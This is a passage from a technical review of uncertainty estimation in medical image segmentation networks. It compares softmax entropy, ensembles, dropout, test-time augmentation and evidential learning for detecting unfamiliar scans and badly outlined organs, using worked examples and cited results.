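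Lambert and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that a network trained only to segment lesions discards information it does not need for that task, including signs that the scan is abnormal, and that training it to label the whole brain forces it to use all of the image.

The paper's feature-distance results suggest this explanation is incomplete. The feature-distance method uses features from the penultimate layer of the same lesion-only networks, and its AUROC was at least 0.88 for every change. The information needed to recognise an unfamiliar scan was therefore still present just before the output, and was lost when the last layer turned the features into probabilities and the score averaged them over the volume.

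The averaging could account for much of the effect. Each scan had about 5.9 million voxels, and nearly all were easy background for a network that segments only lesions. If, for example, 10,000 voxels at the edges of lesions have an uncertainty of 0.3 and all others have 0.0001, the mean is 0.0006. If a corruption then hides the lesions and the network labels everything as background, the mean falls to 0.0001, and the scan looks six times more certain.

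A multi-region network also has uncertain voxels wherever two tissues meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 500,000 of these voxels, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. They would add 0.017 to the mean, and the loss of every lesion would hardly change it. A corruption that blurs the tissue borders and raises their uncertainty to 0.3 would increase the mean by about half. The score could therefore start to flag shifted scans without any change in how well the network recognises lesions.

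The same reasoning fits the one case that became worse. Lambert and colleagues removed slices from the top and bottom of each scan to imitate a faulty file transfer, and the softmax AUROC fell from 0.56 with the lesion-only network to 0.15 with the multi-region one. They do not explain the drop, but if the missing slices count as empty space, the scan loses some of its tissue borders, which lowers a mean that consists mostly of border uncertainty. Checking the number of slices would catch this fault more reliably than any uncertainty score.

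Lambert and colleagues did not test cross-entropy, so some of the lesion-only failure may come from the extreme probabilities that Dice loss favours.

### Shifts that blur the target and shifts that hide it

If the arithmetic above is right, a mean softmax score should rise when a shift spreads probability between classes at many voxels, and fall when the shift removes the target or makes the network assign high probability to the wrong class. A more recent experiment on image quality gives some support for this, although its images were simulated. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026) generated 60 brain MRI volumes, most of them with tumours, trained two small U-Nets on two-dimensional slices, and then degraded the test slices in eight ways.

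Their score is the predictive entropy of 30 predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off, averaged over the slice. This differs from a plain softmax score, but the averaging over the slice is the same. They tested whether the score was higher on failed slices (tumour Dice below 0.65) than on other slices with the same degradation. Lambert and colleagues instead compared corrupted scans with clean ones.

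| Degradation (medium severity) | Mean tumour Dice | AUROC for failed slices |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Occlusion (blank patches) | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

The score flagged failures for the two degradations that change intensities across the whole image, but for occlusion it gave worse segmentations higher confidence. Where a blank patch covers a tumour, the network may label the area as background with high confidence. Occlusion simulates the signal loss that metal implants cause on MRI, so it is the closest case here to a stent.

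The three lowest values are weak evidence. When the average Dice is above 0.93, few of the 120 test slices can have failed, and Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal caution that the milder degradations produced too few failures for a reliable result. Clean slices, brightness changes and image compression produced none. They also propose sending the most uncertain quarter of slices to a radiologist, but they test this on clean images, where removing those slices raises the average Dice of the rest only from 0.990 to 0.994.

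A network can also mark a target that is not there when it is given an unfamiliar scan. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) gave a lung-tumour network CT scans of patients with other conditions, such as blood clots in the lungs or kidney cancer. The network typically marked tumour-like regions with high confidence and only rarely marked nothing. Their softmax baseline averages the softmax score over the predicted tumour, so millions of background voxels do not dilute it, but a confident false tumour still gets a low OOD score.

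When a model segments nothing, there is no predicted region to average over, so researchers have to choose a score for the scan. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan give it the highest possible OOD score in their own detector, because all their in-distribution patients have confirmed tumours. Vasiliuk and colleagues give it the lowest. Two papers that report "softmax entropy over the predicted target" may therefore score the same failure in opposite ways.

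### Softmax entropy as a warning of bad outlines

A hospital may care more about whether a particular organ is badly outlined than about whether the scan is unfamiliar. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether softmax entropy flags badly outlined organs. Its networks outline 126 structures on CT, MRI and cone-beam CT, the lower-quality CT that radiotherapy machines take before treatment.

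The test used 247 CT and 253 MRI scans from collections not used in training. Hémon and colleagues had excluded scans of young children, limbs and heads without much else in view, so the remaining scans were new but not extreme. They counted a structure as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7, and between 10% and 23% of structures failed.

The study compared a 2.5D network, which takes five neighbouring slices at a time as input, with a 3D network, which takes a whole block. For each predicted structure, it averaged the entropy over the voxels inside the structure or over a narrow band around its surface.

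| Score (AUROC for failures) | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy inside the structure | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Softmax entropy near the surface | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicted volume alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement between five networks | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Entropy inside the structure was informative, particularly with the 2.5D network. The 3D network produced better outlines, with a mean Dice of 0.831 on CT against 0.799 for the 2.5D network, but its entropy was a worse guide to its mistakes. Its entropy was also lower in general, averaging 0.028 on CT on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for the 2.5D network.

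Surface entropy did worse because borders are uncertain even in good outlines. In the Lambert study, the score may have worked because of tissue borders, since a corruption could blur all of them at once. Borders are much less informative about which organ in a scan has failed.

For the 3D network, flagging small structures worked better than entropy, partly because small structures fail more often. Among structures below 10 ml, 39% failed, compared with 3% of those of 100 ml or more. When Hémon and colleagues compared structures of similar size, entropy did better than volume, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.70 in the smallest group and 0.85 against 0.63 in the largest. Entropy therefore adds some information beyond size, but disagreement between networks did better still, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.95 in the same groups.

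Two examples show that entropy can miss segmentation errors. On one CT scan, the 3D network labelled part of a large mass as left kidney and gave the kidney a volume of 416 ml instead of 96 ml. On an MRI scan, it found only 26 of the 69 ml of a pancreas. Entropy stayed low on both structures, while the five networks disagreed. Hémon and colleagues picked these cases from failures that disagreement had flagged, so they don't show how common the problem is.

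All of these AUROC values exclude structures that the network missed completely, because there is no predicted region to score. The 2.5D network missed 75 structures (1.6% of its failures) and the 3D network missed 88 (2.6%). Including them would change the AUROC values only slightly, but a score that averages over the predicted region cannot flag an organ that is absent from the output. Checking the output against a list of the organs that should be visible could catch these cases.

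### When is a single prediction enough?

Five networks take several times as long to run as one, so it matters where the extra predictions help. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), the most systematic comparison here, tested 39 ways of producing predictions on real and simulated driving images. One used a single ordinary prediction, and the others combined several, for example by switching off random parts of the network, flipping or rescaling the image, or using earlier video frames.

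Whether the extra predictions helped depended on the task. A single prediction matched or beat the alternatives at finding images with poor results in panoptic segmentation, which separates individual objects such as two adjacent cars. Several predictions often improved results by more than 10% when the task was to detect images with an unfamiliar object inserted. The best measure for that task was mutual information, which can't be calculated from a single prediction.

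The single-prediction baseline was stronger than plain softmax confidence because Smith and Ferrie calculated six uncertainty measures for it and kept the best one for each task. They gave the other methods the same advantage. No single measure was best throughout, and a hospital would have to choose one before seeing the results.

Smith and Ferrie also trained networks on one driving dataset and tested them on the other. Most of the gain from extra predictions in detecting unfamiliar objects remained, but all methods became much worse in absolute terms at failure detection and calibration. Smith and Ferrie consider a single network a decent starting point only where mistakes are not critical. They expect their findings to apply beyond driving but had no suitable dataset to test this. The IMPACT-Seg results differ from theirs on failure detection, with five networks clearly outperforming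 one.

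## Does disagreement between several predictions reveal unfamiliar input?

Two networks that assign the same labels on every training scan can still label a stent differently, one as liver and the other as background, if no training scan contained a stent. Such disagreement suggests that neither network had relevant training data. It is a useful sign only if the predictions differ on unfamiliar tissue and agree on most familiar tissue.

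### Ways to produce several predictions

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at every training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are on when the trained network segments a new scan, but Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off at random. It runs the same scan through the network many times and compares the outputs. This requires only one trained network, which must have dropout layers, but each pass takes about as long as an ordinary prediction. Kahl and colleagues used 10 passes per image, and *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (van Lente, Pluim and colleagues, 2026) used 50.

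Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, found that switching off a larger share of units made the passes differ more and improved the uncertainty estimates. But on abdominal CT, raising the share from 1% to 10% lowered the Dice score from 0.872 to 0.811.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training scans and the random changes that the software makes to them. The main drawback is training time. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, stopped at three networks because each nnU-Net took about 29 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor. Five would have taken about 145 hours, and segmenting each new scan would take five times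 as long as with one network.

Test-time augmentation uses one network and varies the scan instead. The software flips the scan or adds noise, segments each copy, reverses any flips in the outputs and compares them voxel by voxel. Kahl and colleagues used 16 copies of each 3D image, made from eight flips, each with and without noise. nnU-Net already segments mirrored copies and averages the results, so measuring their disagreement would take almost no extra computation if the software kept the separate outputs.

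It is less obvious why sensitivity to flips should indicate a lack of knowledge, and earlier papers disagreed about whether it measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues argue that it is epistemic. Training on flipped and noisy copies teaches a network to give the same output for every copy of a training image. If the outputs differ for a new image, that image must be unlike the training data in some way, and training on it would remove the difference. This argument assumes that training succeeded completely and that the changes at test time match those used in training. In practice, familiar but difficult voxels can also cause disagreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that borders and thin structures tend to do so in blood vessel segmentation.

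### Are nnU-Net's five networks a deep ensemble?

nnU-Net's five cross-validation networks each train on a different 80% of the scans. Researchers often reuse these networks to estimate uncertainty because they need no extra training. The five networks whose disagreement flagged badly outlined organs so well in Hémon and colleagues' study came from cross-validation.

Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, object that this disagreement mixes the randomness of training with the effect of leaving different scans out of each network's training. For example, if the only three training scans with a liver cyst all fall into the same fifth of the data, the network trained without that fifth will never have seen a cyst. It may then disagree with the other four about cysts, even though the full training set contains some. Of the 14 segmentation studies that Kirscher and colleagues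 reviewed, ten used cross-validation networks, and seven of those called them a deep ensemble.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that disagreement within a deep ensemble comes only from the randomness of training. This disagreement therefore leaves out how much the networks would change if the hospital had collected scans from different patients, though that is arguably part of epistemic uncertainty. Cross-validation captures some of this effect because each network learns from a different set of scans.

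Kirscher and colleagues compared deep ensembles of five networks with ensembles of five cross-validation networks on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina. Their outlines were about equally accurate, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated. On pelvic MRI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.7 percentage points for the deep ensembles and 19.3 for the cross-validation ensembles. This may be partly because each network in the deep ensembles was trained on 25% more images.

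Kirscher and colleagues also recommend deep ensembles for finding failures, but the evidence is weak. They ranked scans by how little the networks' outlines overlapped, removed the most uncertain ones, and measured the quality of the remaining segmentations. Deep ensembles did slightly better than cross-validation networks on all three datasets, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On shifted data, such as photographs from another eye clinic, neither method was consistently better. They did not test whether disagreement could tell shifted scans from familiar ones, so their results are not a reason to avoid cross-validation networks for that purpose.

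### How the entropy decomposition treats three voxels

Suppose that $M$ predictions give a voxel the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The decomposition of predictive entropy is then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

The table applies it to three voxels, with five networks that each choose between liver and background. Entropy is in bits, so two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1.

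| Voxel | Liver probability from each network | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| All unsure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All confident and wrong | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

For the first voxel, a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy averages 0.58 bits over the five networks, which leaves 0.42 bits of disagreement.

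The first two voxels have the same average probability and predictive entropy, but their mutual information differs. The second could be an ordinary voxel on the blurred edge of the liver, where all the networks have learned that either label is possible. There is more reason to suspect that the first is unfamiliar.

The third voxel lies inside a stent, but all five networks label it as liver. Its mutual information is zero, the same as at the liver edge, and its predictive entropy is much lower than at the edge, so neither measure would flag it.

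### When the networks make the same mistake

In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) use this kind of shared error to argue that disagreement can't fully measure uncertainty. Disagreement reflects only differences between the explanations that an ensemble's networks have learned, so it misses uncertainty about explanations that none of them learned. Five nnU-Nets share an architecture, a loss and most of their training scans, so they may all have learned the same features and may all mistake metal for the same organ.

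Javanbakhat and colleagues found little diversity even among 20 networks trained from scratch. The networks' softmax outputs were strongly correlated on all three datasets. Strong correlation alone is not a fault, since accurate networks will agree on easy voxels. But the ensemble also gave low entropy on blurred and rotated brain scans, even though its segmentations had become worse.

A method that saves networks at intervals during one long training run was more successful. It adds noise to the training and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which pushes the network towards different solutions. The saved networks were less correlated and generally more uncertain on shifted scans. But they were less accurate on familiar scans, with a Dice score of 0.83 on abdominal CT compared with 0.88 for the ensemble, so part of the extra uncertainty may come from worse networks.

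More training data could make disagreement less useful. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, only one set of weights would remain plausible. Mutual information would then be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, in which only the last layer had a range of plausible weights. As they added training images, detection of unfamiliar images got worse and approached that of a single network.

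Their experiment is a favourable case for the argument because a last layer has relatively few weights. Enough data can determine all of them, which also fixes the layer's output for unfamiliar input. A full segmentation network has millions of weights, and even unlimited scans without stents might leave its response to metal undetermined. Disagreement can therefore persist in a full network, but this is not guaranteed.

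Mutual information also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of predictions, which is 1.58 bits for three networks and 2.32 bits for five. With only two classes, it can't exceed 1 bit however many networks there are. Once the networks are confident and evenly split, more unfamiliar input can't raise it further. Aldomà and colleagues point out that different degrees of shift can therefore produce similar values.

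In their own experiment, they trained five networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs and added pictures of house numbers to the test set. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but so did many familiar photographs. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers, and it mostly rose and fell with expected entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports more favourable results for mutual information, which was the best of three epistemic measures at detecting unfamiliar images for a CIFAR-10 network. That comparison doesn't show that epistemic measures beat plain entropy, and the paper cautions that the ranking may depend on the shift.

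### Tests on shapes, lung nodules and street scenes

In *VALUES*, Kahl and colleagues tested whether the two types of uncertainty separate in practice. They started with synthetic 3D images, where they could control both types. The networks learned to segment spheres, and the unfamiliar test images contained cubes, spheres of a different brightness and spheres cut off by the image border. In one version, all the objects had sharp edges. In another, half the training images and the familiar test images had blurred edges that three simulated experts outlined differently, while the unfamiliar images stayed sharp.

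The medical test used small CT cubes, 64 voxels wide, each centred on a lung nodule that four radiologists had outlined. For the texture shift, the networks trained on solid and partly solid nodules and were then tested on non-solid ones. For the malignancy shift, they trained on benign nodules and were tested on malignant ones. In the street test, the networks trained on scenes from a computer game and were tested on photographs of real streets. Kahl and colleagues made the street labels ambiguous by randomly swapping some classes for an alternative label a third of the time.

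The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, averaged over three training runs. For shapes and nodules, an image's score is the sum of the uncertainties in its most uncertain small window. For streets, it is the sum over the whole image.

| OOD score | Sharp shapes | Blurred shapes | Nodule texture | Nodule malignancy | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, softmax | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
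| Dropout, mutual information | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Augmentation, mutual information | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Five networks, expected entropy | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

On sharp shapes, the choice of which part of the five networks' entropy to use made almost no difference. On blurred shapes, predictive entropy did no better than guessing because the familiar images also had high entropy, but mutual information still reached 0.85. The street results follow the same pattern, so decomposing the entropy helps most when familiar images are ambiguous.

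The results for lung nodules are less encouraging. All six scores detected malignant nodules about equally well, so using five networks instead of one helped little. Since expected entropy did as well as mutual information, the malignant nodules may simply have had more ambiguous edges.

For the texture shift, mutual information from five networks had the highest score in the table, but it reached only 0.65. The shift was serious, lowering the Dice score from 0.81 to 0.61 in a preliminary test. The 0.65 figure is imprecise because the detection test had only 20 non-solid nodules and 42 familiar ones.

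The aggregation rule mattered about as much as the method. When Kahl and colleagues averaged only the voxels above an uncertainty threshold, the five-network result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 for the texture shift but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for the malignancy shift. A hospital would have to choose a rule without knowing which shift it will encounter.

Kahl and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty maps were high in the right places. If the two types of uncertainty separate, expected entropy should be high where experts disagree and mutual information should not. With five networks, the correlation with expert disagreement on the synthetic shapes was 0.84 for expected entropy and 0.51 for mutual information. For the nodules in the texture test, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.39, so mutual information was also fairly high at nodule borders where radiologists disagree. The researchers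 conclude that the two types separate on simulated data but not necessarily on real data.

Ensembles were the only method consistently better than average at OOD detection when results were averaged over measures and aggregation rules. Test-time augmentation was usually average or better, and Kahl and colleagues recommend it as an alternative that needs less compute. This ranking may not hold for other tasks. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared the two methods for deciding which outputs need human review. Ensembles did better on two datasets, worse on a third, and not significantly differently on the fourth.

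### Corrupted brain scans

Shet and colleagues tested their three nnU-Nets on 271 brain tumour MRI cases that none of the networks had trained on. They added noise, uneven brightness, blur or a change in contrast, and compared the networks' disagreement with the softmax uncertainty of one network.

Under the strongest uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between the three networks rose by 23% under the same brightness change and by 31% under the strongest blur. Shet and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive indicator of a shift.

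The percentages exaggerate the gap, because the measure of disagreement was the variance of the three probabilities, which squares the differences between them. A 23% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of about 11% in the typical difference, roughly twice the single network's 5%.

It is also unclear how well the score would flag individual corrupted scans. An average can rise by 23% while most corrupted scans stay within the normal range, and Shet and colleagues do not report an AUROC for separating corrupted scans from clean ones. They also measured disagreement only in and around the predicted tumour and the expert's outline, and a hospital would not have that outline for a new patient.

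They also submitted five cross-validation networks to the official test of the BraTS-GoAT challenge, a competition on segmenting varied brain tumours. The networks' main weakness was that they missed small lesions separate from the main tumour. The challenge results did not include the information needed to check whether the networks disagreed about these lesions. If all five confidently labelled a lesion as background, their disagreement would be close to zero, as with the stent voxel above.

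### A perfect result on prostate MRI

The strongest result comes from online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff take an MRI scan just before each treatment and adjust the plan while the patient waits in the machine. Van Lente and colleagues trained a 2D U-Net with dropout to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum on these scans. They computed the mutual information of 50 passes and averaged it over each scan. This score separated all familiar scans from all unfamiliar ones.

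The familiar test set had 65 scans of 10 prostate cancer patients. The unfamiliar set had scans of 10 healthy volunteers, taken with a different MRI sequence, balanced steady-state free precession. The network did much worse on the volunteers, so a warning would have been useful. Dice scores fell from 86% to 65% for the prostate, from 95% to 78% for the bladder and from 87% to 64% for the rectum.

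As a test of OOD detection, though, it was fairly easy. The new sequence changed the contrast of the whole image, and a scanner normally records the sequence in the image file, so a simple software check could catch the same mistake. Unlike the patients, the volunteers also had healthy prostates and had not followed a drinking schedule, which affects bladder size. Van Lente and colleagues acknowledge these differences and recommend testing other shifts, such as severe artefacts and female anatomy.

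Ten unfamiliar scans are too few to establish a low error rate. A detector that misses one in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Perfect separation means that a suitable threshold existed for these scans, but van Lente and colleagues did not fix one in advance and test it on new scans. Average predictive entropy also rose on the volunteers, and the study did not compare its results with a single softmax prediction, so it doesn't show that disagreement was necessary.

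Other changes of image type have been harder to detect. When Javanbakhat and colleagues trained networks on abdominal CT and tested them on MRI, segmentation became much worse, but none of their methods gave high entropy. The ensemble was only slightly more uncertain than dropout or a single network. This does not directly contradict the prostate result, because they looked at entropy instead of mutual information and did not measure how well it separated familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. Low entropy on unfamiliar scans can still separate the two if entropy is even lower on familiar scans.

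Another of their tests used kidney CT scans with random parts covered by blank boxes. On these scans, several passes with dropout gave even lower uncertainty than a single ordinary prediction.

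## Can one network be trained to report its own uncertainty?

Training and running five networks takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have tried to make one network output an uncertainty value for each voxel. This is difficult because experts can label the tissue in training scans but not how uncertain a network should be about it. The uncertainty value therefore has to come from the form of the output, from a penalty in the loss or from the network's own mistakes.

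### Evidence instead of softmax

Evidential deep learning replaces softmax with an output that can stay low for every class at once. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *TBraTS*, applied it to brain tumour segmentation. The last layer still gives each class a raw score $z_k$, and the softplus function turns this score into non-negative evidence, $e_k = \ln(1 + e^{z_k})$. With $C$ classes, the remaining steps are

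$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If $S$ is large, the distribution is concentrated around one set, $p_1, \dots, p_C$. If all the evidence is zero, every set is equally likely and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. As evidence accumulates, $u$ falls towards 0. The fractions $e_k/S$ and $u$ add up to 1, so $u$ is a share assigned to no class, and softmax has no such share.

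The first row of the table uses an example from a follow-up paper, *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by utilizing Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The other two rows use invented evidence.

| Voxel | Evidence for liver, spleen, background | Dirichlet parameters | Class probabilities | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much evidence for one class | 40, 1, 1 | 41, 2, 2 | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.07 |
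| Much evidence, but divided | 20, 20, 2 | 21, 21, 3 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Little evidence | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.39, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.83 |

Predictive entropy is high for both the second and third voxels, but $u$ is high only for the third. Ideally, an ambiguous border would look like the second voxel and a stent like the third. Evidence also preserves the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −1, −4 and −5, but $u$ is 0.33 for the first set and 0.90 for the second.

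Zou, Yuan and colleagues tested the method on MRI scans of 335 patients with brain tumours, using 265 for training, 35 for validation and 35 for testing. The only shift they tested was Gaussian noise, added to the test scans in increasing amounts. Two standard networks, V-Net and Attention U-Net, lost accuracy quickly as the noise increased, and the evidential versions lost it more slowly. Calibration and the overlap between uncertain and wrong voxels also declined more slowly with the evidential versions than with dropout or an ensemble.

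The evidential V-Net took 5 seconds per scan and the evidential Attention U-Net took 0.9 seconds, compared with 106 seconds for dropout and 195 seconds for the ensemble. But the dropout and ensemble baselines used a plain U-Net, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the evidential output from that of the architecture. The study did not test whether $u$ could separate noisy scans from clean ones, and noise is a very different shift from an unfamiliar object.

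### Does the training loss identify epistemic uncertainty?

The TBraTS loss has three parts. The first is cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, which equals $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$ for a voxel whose correct class is $y$. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The second part penalises evidence for wrong classes, and the third is the soft Dice loss.

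For a voxel with three possible classes and evidence only for the correct one, the first part of the loss is 1.5 with no evidence, 0.048 with evidence of 40 and 0.005 with evidence of 400. The penalty stays at zero because there is no evidence for a wrong class, and the Dice loss also improves as the correct probability approaches 1. More evidence therefore always lowers the loss at a clearly labelled voxel, and the final amount of evidence depends on when training stops. As with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss does not require low evidence at a stent.

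Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the problem is more general. Suppose a learner estimates a coin's probability of heads after seeing six heads in ten tosses. It should favour values near 0.6 but remain unsure. If the loss is cross-entropy averaged over the learner's distribution of possible values, any spread around 0.6 increases the loss. The best distribution therefore puts all its weight on exactly 0.6, which leaves no uncertainty. The learner would be equally certain after any number of tosses.

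Each coin toss provides a label, heads or tails, but never a sample of the probability itself. Labels can show whether a predicted probability is too high, but not how widely a learner should spread its belief about that probability, because that spread depends on how much data the learner has seen and what it assumed beforehand.

A common remedy is to add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that pulls the distribution towards a uniform one. Bengs and colleagues simulated this for a fair coin. The table shows the entropy of the best distribution they found, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means complete ignorance.

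| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After the same ten tosses, the learner can appear completely certain or almost completely ignorant, depending on the penalty weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. For a given $\lambda$ of at least 0.1, the uncertainty falls as the tosses accumulate. But 1,000 tosses with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 give the same uncertainty as 100,000 with a $\lambda$ of 10, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. Evidential training applies it to every example, so more data would not weaken it.

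Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what happens in that case. They point out an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, the penalty rules out complete certainty. For several common evidential losses, the best Dirichlet parameters are instead

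$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. These parameters always add up to $C + 1/\lambda$. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, every familiar voxel therefore has $u = 3/103$, or 0.03, whether it lies deep in the liver or on a blurred edge. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value is 0.23. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data are added. The formula does not cover TBraTS exactly, because its penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes.

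Shen and colleagues confirmed the effect with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. As they added training images, accuracy rose but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

### Why evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar input

Like softmax confidence, $u$ can help detect unfamiliar input even if its absolute level is wrong, as long as it ranks images correctly. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks work this way, much like detectors based on the energy score. Training raises total evidence on familiar images, and the total may be lower on others. In their tests, a smaller $\lambda$, which raises the evidence target for familiar images, always improved detection of unfamiliar ones.

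Evidential networks therefore share the energy score's weakness on extreme inputs. If even one class's logit keeps rising, its evidence grows without limit and $u$ falls toward zero. $u$ approaches 1 only if all the logits keep falling. Some methods try to prevent high evidence on unfamiliar input by training on outside images or synthetic anomalies. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from outside images, and the results depended on the architecture.

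Their own method trains several networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. It was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar photographs, and its uncertainty shrank as data were added. A new image needs only one pass through the final network, but the developer still has to train all the networks.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts clicks in search results, accepts the criticism of evidential learning but still treats the output as a useful heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives a new loss from possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory for describing incomplete knowledge.

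Treating $u$ as a heuristic is reasonable if someone has tested it on the relevant shift. In *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation*, Li, Sui and colleagues (2025) report better results than earlier methods on out-of-distribution medical images. They train the uncertainty map directly, using rules about how uncertainty should relate to noise and changes in brightness at boundaries. These rules suit noisy or blurred scans better than scans containing a stent, which can have sharp edges and little noise.

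### Why models of expert disagreement measure something else

Two other designs produce uncertainty estimates from one trained network, but they are meant to imitate the variety of outlines that experts draw. The probabilistic U-Net combines a U-Net with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns a distribution over short lists of numbers called latent codes. For a new scan, the software picks several codes at random and produces a complete outline from each. If four radiologists had disagreed about whether to include a lung nodule's faint rim, some of these outlines should include it and others should leave it out.

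*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) describes a network that predicts a normal distribution over the logits of the whole image. Drawing each voxel's label separately would scatter holes through the rim, so the distribution needs correlations that make neighbouring voxels change together. A full table of correlations would be too large. For a 128 × 128 × 128 patch, which has about 2.1 million logits per class, it would need 4.4 trillion entries for just one class. The network instead predicts a few patterns of joint variation, plus independent variation at each voxel.

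Both designs model aleatoric uncertainty, so a good model should reproduce the radiologists' disagreement about faint rims however many nodules it trains on. But the training scans contain no expert opinions about stents. The network has to extrapolate its latent codes or logit distribution to a stent, just as an ordinary network extrapolates its softmax probabilities, and the resulting outlines may all match.

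Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023) added epistemic uncertainty to a stochastic segmentation network in *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. After ordinary training, they measured how sharply the loss rises when each weight changes. Weights that can change a lot with little effect on the loss are poorly determined by the data, so the method varies them more when it samples alternative versions of the network. It needs only one training run, but several predictions per new image.

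They tested the method on shifted data. For a network that outlines skin lesions, they used images of healthy skin and smartphone photographs. For brain and prostate MRI, they simulated artefacts such as ghosting and spikes. When combined with certain measures of disagreement, the method was the best on average at detecting shifted images, though dropout did better on the brain scans. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty detected the shifts about as well as epistemic ones, so the two types were still poorly separated.

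### Learning from known mistakes

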